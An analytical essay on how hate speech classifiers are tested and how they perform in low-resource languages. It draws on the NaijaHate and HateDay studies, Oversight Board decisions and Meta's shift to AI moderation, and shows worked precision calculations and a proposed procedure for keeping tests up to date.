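Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues (2024) studied Nigerian Twitter in *NaijaHate*. Most tweets there are in English, and others are in Nigerian Pidgin, Hausa or Yoruba. They collected 2.2 billion tweets from users who gave a location in Nigeria and drew 30,000 at random as a test set. Four Nigerians, one each from the Hausa, Yoruba, Igbo and Fulani ethnic groups, labelled the tweets, with three of them judging each one. Only about 48 of the 30,000 tweets (0.16%) were hateful.

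The team also gathered training tweets in the usual way, by searching for 89 hateful terms and 45 terms for communities that are often attacked. A third of these tweets were hateful. Yet about 94% of the hateful tweets in the random sample contained none of the search terms. The hateful terms came from existing lexicons and online dictionaries, so local specialists might have produced a better list. Still, any test that relies on keywords, as much of AfriHate does, probably leaves out a lot of the hate speech that people post.

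The best models reached an average precision of 83% to 90% on conventional test sets but only 34% on a random sample of Nigerian tweets. Average precision combines precision and recall across all thresholds. Local training data made a big difference. A model trained on American posts scored 84% on other posts from the same collection but 0.6% on the Nigerian sample.

In *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) extended this approach to eight languages, including Arabic, Indonesian and Turkish, and to English tweets from India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States. They labelled 20,000 tweets for each of these 12 groups, all from 21 September 2022. Average precision was 9.4% on these tweets, compared with 40% on existing academic datasets and 87.2% on HateCheck, a set of functional tests. The best systems averaged 23% in the European languages and 9% in the others.

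These figures are uncertain because the samples contained as few as 31 hateful tweets (in Kenya). HateDay also covers only languages that already had a hate speech dataset, so it is not direct evidence about a language with as little data as Twi.

### What rarity does to precision

Part of the drop is simple arithmetic, because precision falls as hateful posts become rarer:

precision = recall × share hateful / (recall × share hateful + false positive rate × share harmless)

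The system in the opening example caught 80% of hateful posts and wrongly flagged 6.3% of harmless ones. Its precision was 40% in that example, but it would be far lower at the lower rates of hateful posts found on Twitter.

| Share of posts that are hateful | Precision |
|---|---|
| 50%, as in a balanced test | 93% |
| 5% | 40% |
| 0.29%, the average in a later study of eight languages on Twitter | 3.6% |
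| 0.16%, as in NaijaHate | 2.0% |

At the Nigerian rate, 49 of every 50 posts that this system flagged would be harmless. For even half of its flags to be correct, it could wrongly flag no more than about one in 780 harmless posts. A balanced test with 500 harmless items can't show whether a system meets that limit, because a system that does would wrongly flag fewer than one of them on average. This is true even if local linguists and sociologists have chosen every item well.

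Average precision falls for the same reason. A system that ranks posts at random scores about 50% on a balanced test but 0.16% on the NaijaHate sample, so the model's 34% there is far better than chance. The fall from about 90% to 34% therefore overstates how much worse the model is at recognising hate. Still, automatic removal would wrongly take down many more legitimate posts than the conventional score suggests.

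Harmless posts are also harder to classify than many test builders assume. In HateDay, about a third of the 50 tweets that the best system rated most hateful in each group were insults or profanity that didn't attack a protected group. Such tweets were 2.5 times as common as hateful ones in French and 19 times as common in Portuguese. Other false alarms quoted hate speech, as when a user asked whether a political scientist had called Ukrainians subhuman. A functional test may well check for such quotations, but its score won't show how often they occur.

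One remedy is to report several scores. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026) gives separate results for random posts, moderated posts, "near-moderated" posts and safe posts. A test builder could likewise score local items and random items separately, and use the random items to estimate precision.

### Can a test pick the right system?

HateDay's results also allow a direct check of how useful the older tests are. The table gives the average precision of Perspective API, the toxicity classifier, on HateCheck and on the random tweets.

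| | HateCheck | Random tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 89.6% | 10.2% |
| English | 95.1% | 10.1% |
| French | 96.9% | 37.7% |
| German | 96.0% | 18.8% |
| Portuguese | 94.6% | 14.5% |
| Spanish | 96.0% | 34.1% |

HateCheck scores are a poor guide to how well Perspective works in a given language. Its scores for English and French differ by less than two points on HateCheck but by almost 28 points on real tweets. Some of the gap on real tweets is probably because hateful tweets are rarer in English.

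HateCheck scores were a much better guide to which system would perform best on random tweets than scores on academic datasets. Tonneau and colleagues compared Perspective, two general language models and the best open-source classifier for each language. The system that scored highest on HateCheck also scored highest on random tweets in all six languages. For the academic datasets, this was true in only four of eight languages. In Indonesian, the best open-source classifier scored 90% on academic data and 3.5% on random tweets, while Perspective scored 66% and 11%. The classifier may have been trained on some of the same academic data, which would have inflated its score there.

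This is encouraging for functional tests, but Perspective was well ahead of most rivals, so the better system was usually easy to identify. In English, the open-source classifier came last on HateCheck but nearly matched Perspective on real tweets. A company choosing between two similar systems would take a risk by relying on HateCheck alone.

HateDay also supports choosing protected groups carefully. Systems did better where the groups covered by academic datasets matched the groups that people actually attacked (a correlation of 0.76), while the amount of labelled data made no clear difference. The targets varied between samples, with religious hatred making up 41% of hate speech in the Indian sample and political hatred 66% in the German one. The correlation rests on only 12 data points and could have other causes. India, for instance, had a good match but also the most hate speech, and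 more hate speech raises average precision by itself. Still, the result fits the argument for getting local advice on the list of targets before anyone writes test items.

### What stayed online

A platform may leave a hateful post up even when its moderation system recognises it. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, a 2026 study by many of the same researchers, enlarged the HateDay samples and checked which tweets were still available five months later. Only 20% of the hateful tweets were gone, including those deleted by their users. Account suspensions, which were certainly Twitter's decision, accounted for less than half of the removals.

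After adjusting for other differences, the researchers found that hateful tweets were about as likely to disappear as neutral ones, while scams were 29 percentage points more likely to, so Twitter was evidently able to enforce some of its rules. The removal rate for hate speech was 26% in English, 22% in Arabic and 9% in Portuguese (three of 32 tweets). The samples were too small to reliably detect gaps between languages of less than about 18 points, so the study doesn't show whether English speakers were better protected. Elon Musk took over the company during the five months studied, but the researchers attribute most of the enforcement they observed to the earlier team.

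The study then simulated a system in which software ranks tweets and people review the highest-ranked. With the number of moderators Twitter had reported, this would have prevented, on average across six languages, about a quarter of the engagement with hateful tweets. English, French and German users would have benefited noticeably, while Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese would have remained "effectively unmoderated". A better Arabic test might improve the ranking, but people would still have to review the posts.

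### Interviews and reports from users

Field studies can show how a system fails in languages for which nobody has a random sample. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US non-profit, compared moderation in Maghrebi Arabic, Kiswahili, Tamil and Quechua. *Platform Oversight in Practice* (Chala, 2026) summarises the findings as persistent gaps in moderation capacity, consistent enforcement and appeals. Chala adds that companies often outsource the work and give moderators posts in dialects or from cultures they don't know well. If a moderator from Cairo misreads Moroccan posts, for example, then making "fewer mistakes than human reviewers" is a low standard for a system that Moroccan users rely on.

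Mukherjee, Elswah and Abidin (2026), in *Digital Intersectionality and Marginalization in the Majority World*, describe a newer study of Quechua by Dhanaraj Thakur. Moderators told him that some terms in the platforms' rules had no Quechua equivalent. The companies write the rules in English and translate them into Spanish, and the moderators must then adapt the Spanish to Quechua. A test builder might therefore need a linguist to work on the policy before anyone can label test items.

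Thakur also ran a classifier over 28,625 comments on the accounts of six Quechua women, and it marked 15.3% as gender-based violence. This figure is less reliable than the interview evidence. About 30% of the comments were in Quechua, but the classifier was trained on Spanish and English, so it could have missed a lot of abuse. False positives could also have inflated the figure. A classifier that wrongly flagged 6.3% of harmless comments would flag about 6% of all comments even if none were abusive.

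Mukherjee and colleagues also describe a study in which Gamage and colleagues held workshops about deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio made with AI) with 49 people in Sri Lanka, India and Bangladesh. Participants had checked material in Sinhala, Bengali, Tamil and Hindi, concluded that it was fake, and reported it to platforms. They said the platforms left it online but removed comparable material in English.

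These accounts are good evidence that the reporting system sometimes fails in those languages, and the participants could explain what happened at each stage. But the accounts can't show how often it fails, because people are more likely to remember a report that the platform ignored, and the "comparable" English deepfakes may have had more views or more reports. A stronger study would report matched items in several languages to the platform and record how long each stayed up.

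### What the Oversight Board's cases can show

Meta's Oversight Board is an independent body that reviews a small selection of the company's moderation decisions and publishes its reasons. Chala analysed 147 of its decisions from 2020 to 2025. When the full Board reviewed a case, it overturned Meta's decision in 64% of English cases and 73% of non-English ones. This difference could easily be due to chance, but with only 72 full-Board cases, the analysis could have missed even a real gap of 20 points.

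Language was more clearly linked to the procedure used. About half of the English cases ended in a summary decision, in which Meta reverses its own decision after the Board takes up the case, compared with 28% of the non-English cases. Mukherjee and colleagues interpret this as a sign that Meta is more willing to correct its own mistakes in English.

One problem with that interpretation is that the decisions didn't state the content's language in 75 of the 147 cases, and Chala counted all of these as English. Only 18 cases were identifiably English. Chala argues that this makes any real difference look smaller, which would be true if the missing labels were unrelated to procedure. But if summary decisions omit the language more often, perhaps because they are shorter, the method would create a difference where none existed. Checking the language of the original posts in the 75 cases would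 show whether the difference is real.

Case counts also can't measure how often a platform makes mistakes. The Board chooses cases that raise difficult or important questions, so overturning two thirds of them doesn't mean Meta gets two thirds of its decisions wrong. The Board's cases are more useful for finding hard examples. Each published decision includes the platform's rule, the local context and a reasoned answer, which is more than most gold labels have.

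### Meta's move to AI moderation

In March 2026 Meta announced plans to use more advanced AI in moderation. According to *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*, an article from the digital rights network APC, the company said in May that it would cut 8,000 jobs, including some in the teams that deal with abuse. Meta also planned to automate 90% of content moderation, according to reports in June.

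In November, Meta employees told the *Guardian* that the change had been a mess. Harrison Dupré (2026) summarises their complaints in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*. The AI systems miss nuance, especially outside English, and take down posts that should stay up. Some teams have only half or two thirds of their former staff, and users find it harder to get a mistake corrected.

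Meta replied that in its latest tests the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people when enforcing against violating content, and found 10% more violations. Both accounts could be accurate, because Meta's figures are averages and its statement doesn't break them down by language. Suppose that 90% of decisions are in languages the AI handles well, where it makes 20% fewer mistakes than people, and 10% are in languages where it makes 50% more. (These figures are invented.) If people make mistakes at the same rate everywhere, the AI's total relative to theirs is

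0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.87

That is 13% fewer mistakes overall, even though speakers of the second group of languages are much worse off. The employees' accounts can't establish that this is happening, because employees see individual errors rather than error rates, and people whose colleagues are losing their jobs to software may judge it harshly. But the employees have identified where Meta should publish separate figures.

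Meta would also need to say who decided what counted as a mistake, and whether they knew the local insults. The comparison with human reviewers matters just as much. According to APC, a consultancy hired by Meta found that Facebook had "only two resource persons" for Sinhala around the time of Sri Lanka's anti-Muslim riots in 2018. For a language with so few reviewers, even an error-prone AI system might be an improvement.

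Outsiders can sometimes test the live system. APC describes a 2024 investigation in which investigators submitted 22 anti-Muslim ads to Meta in Hindi, Gujarati, Kannada, Bengali and English. Meta approved 14 of them, and three more after small changes. This is stronger evidence that the safeguards failed on these ads than a benchmark score would be, because the ads went through Meta's actual review process. The test didn't measure how often Meta wrongly rejects harmless ads, and Meta may review ordinary posts differently from ads.

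The Oversight Board may be able to find out more, since it has early, confidential access to Meta's new system. In October it announced research on language models in moderation (*Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation*, 2026), and it has asked the public for evidence on low-resource languages, appeals, and ways to test and audit such systems. The Board sees better moderation in low-resource languages as a potential benefit of the technology, and trouble with sarcasm and coded language as a risk. The announcement contains no findings. Error rates for each language would be a big improvement on the current averages, if the Board can publish them.

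### Rules, context and appeals

A test can predict performance on a platform only if its labels follow the platform's rules. HateDay counted attacks on political groups as hate speech, including a German tweet that called the Greens vermin. By that definition, 1.0% of German tweets were hateful, compared with 0.25% when the researchers later applied Twitter's own policy. Under Twitter's policy, a system that reproduced HateDay's German labels perfectly would therefore be wrong about roughly three quarters of the tweets it flagged. A specialist may have good reasons to include political hatred in the test, but those items need their own label so that a tester can score them separately.

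A language model's instructions can cause the same mismatch. The 2026 Twitter study found that GPT-5.1 caught most hateful tweets but had very low precision. The study's prompt described "subtle or implicit negativity" towards a group as hate, while the human annotators looked for direct attacks and incitement. Some of the model's false positives may therefore have been correct under the prompt. A newer model given the full policy would probably do better, as general models did when Majumdar and colleagues gave them Bluesky's rules.

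Context is harder to include in a test. About 57% of the tweets in HateDay's random samples by language were replies, but the annotators saw only the text of each tweet. One reply says of illegal migrants that "they say it themselves", and readers can't tell whether the tweet is hateful without knowing what "it" refers to. A moderator can open the conversation to find out. A test made of isolated sentences may be too hard in such cases, because it leaves out information that a real system could use, and too easy in others, because its writers have made every insult clear without context. Including the previous post and the topic of the discussion would make items more realistic, although a sentence-level classifier couldn't use the additional text.

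Successful appeals are an easy source of real errors, but a biased one, because they come from people who know they can appeal and can manage the process. According to research that Chala cites, more than two thirds of appeals to the Oversight Board in 2021 came from the Global North. A test based on appeals could easily repeat the imbalance it was supposed to fix.

### Keeping a test up to date

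Because slurs change quickly, a fixed test soon goes out of date. Systems' scores on it may even rise over time, because developers train on its items and add its slurs to their word lists, while the newest slurs aren't in it. HateDay can't show how quickly this happens, since all its tweets come from one day. NaijaHate covers 2007 to 2023, but 48 hateful tweets over 16 years are too few to compare one year with another.

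Local specialists could keep a test current by reviewing a platform's recent decisions. A practical procedure might be:

1. Every few months, the platform draws random samples in each language from posts it removed, posts it left up and decisions it reversed on appeal.
2. Native speakers label the posts without seeing what the system decided.
3. Specialists examine the errors and disputed posts, and record whether the cause was an unfamiliar word, missing context, unusual spelling or an unclear rule.
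4. The builders write new items for the common causes and retire items that people no longer say.

Posts left up are the most expensive part. In the 2026 Twitter study, an average of 0.29% of tweets were hateful, so reviewing 1,000 random tweets would turn up about three hateful ones. The best classifiers placed about half of the hateful tweets in the top 3.2% of their rankings. Reviewing 1,000 tweets from that top group would turn up about

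1,000 × (0.5 × 0.0029) / 0.032 ≈ 45

Reviewing the tweets that the classifier scores highest turns up 15 times as many hateful tweets as reviewing the same number chosen at random. But the hateful tweets outside that top group are the ones the classifier recognises worst, and they probably include much of the unfamiliar slang. Specialists would need to find them in other ways, such as reading the forums where new terms spread or asking the people whom the terms target. The builder should also record how each post entered the sample, so that the tester can correctly weight the few hateful posts found at random.

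The closest working example is how NaijaHate extended its training data. NaijaHate trained a model, ran it on 100 million tweets, had Nigerian annotators label 100 of the tweets it rated most likely to be hateful, and then retrained it with the new labels. After 25 rounds, about 72% of the hateful tweets found this way contained none of the original keywords, compared with 7.5% in the keyword-based sample. Repeated review by local people can therefore find forms of hate speech that a keyword list misses. However, this process added archived tweets to a training set; it did not update a test with mistakes from a live platform.

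Refreshing a test also makes its scores harder to compare over time. If recall falls from 80% to 70% after an update, the system may have got worse or the new items may be harder. Keeping one block of items unchanged and running both versions of the test on the same system would help show which happened. New items should stay private for a while so that developers can't train on them. Outside researchers could do much of this work, but only the platform can supply a random sample of its own decisions.
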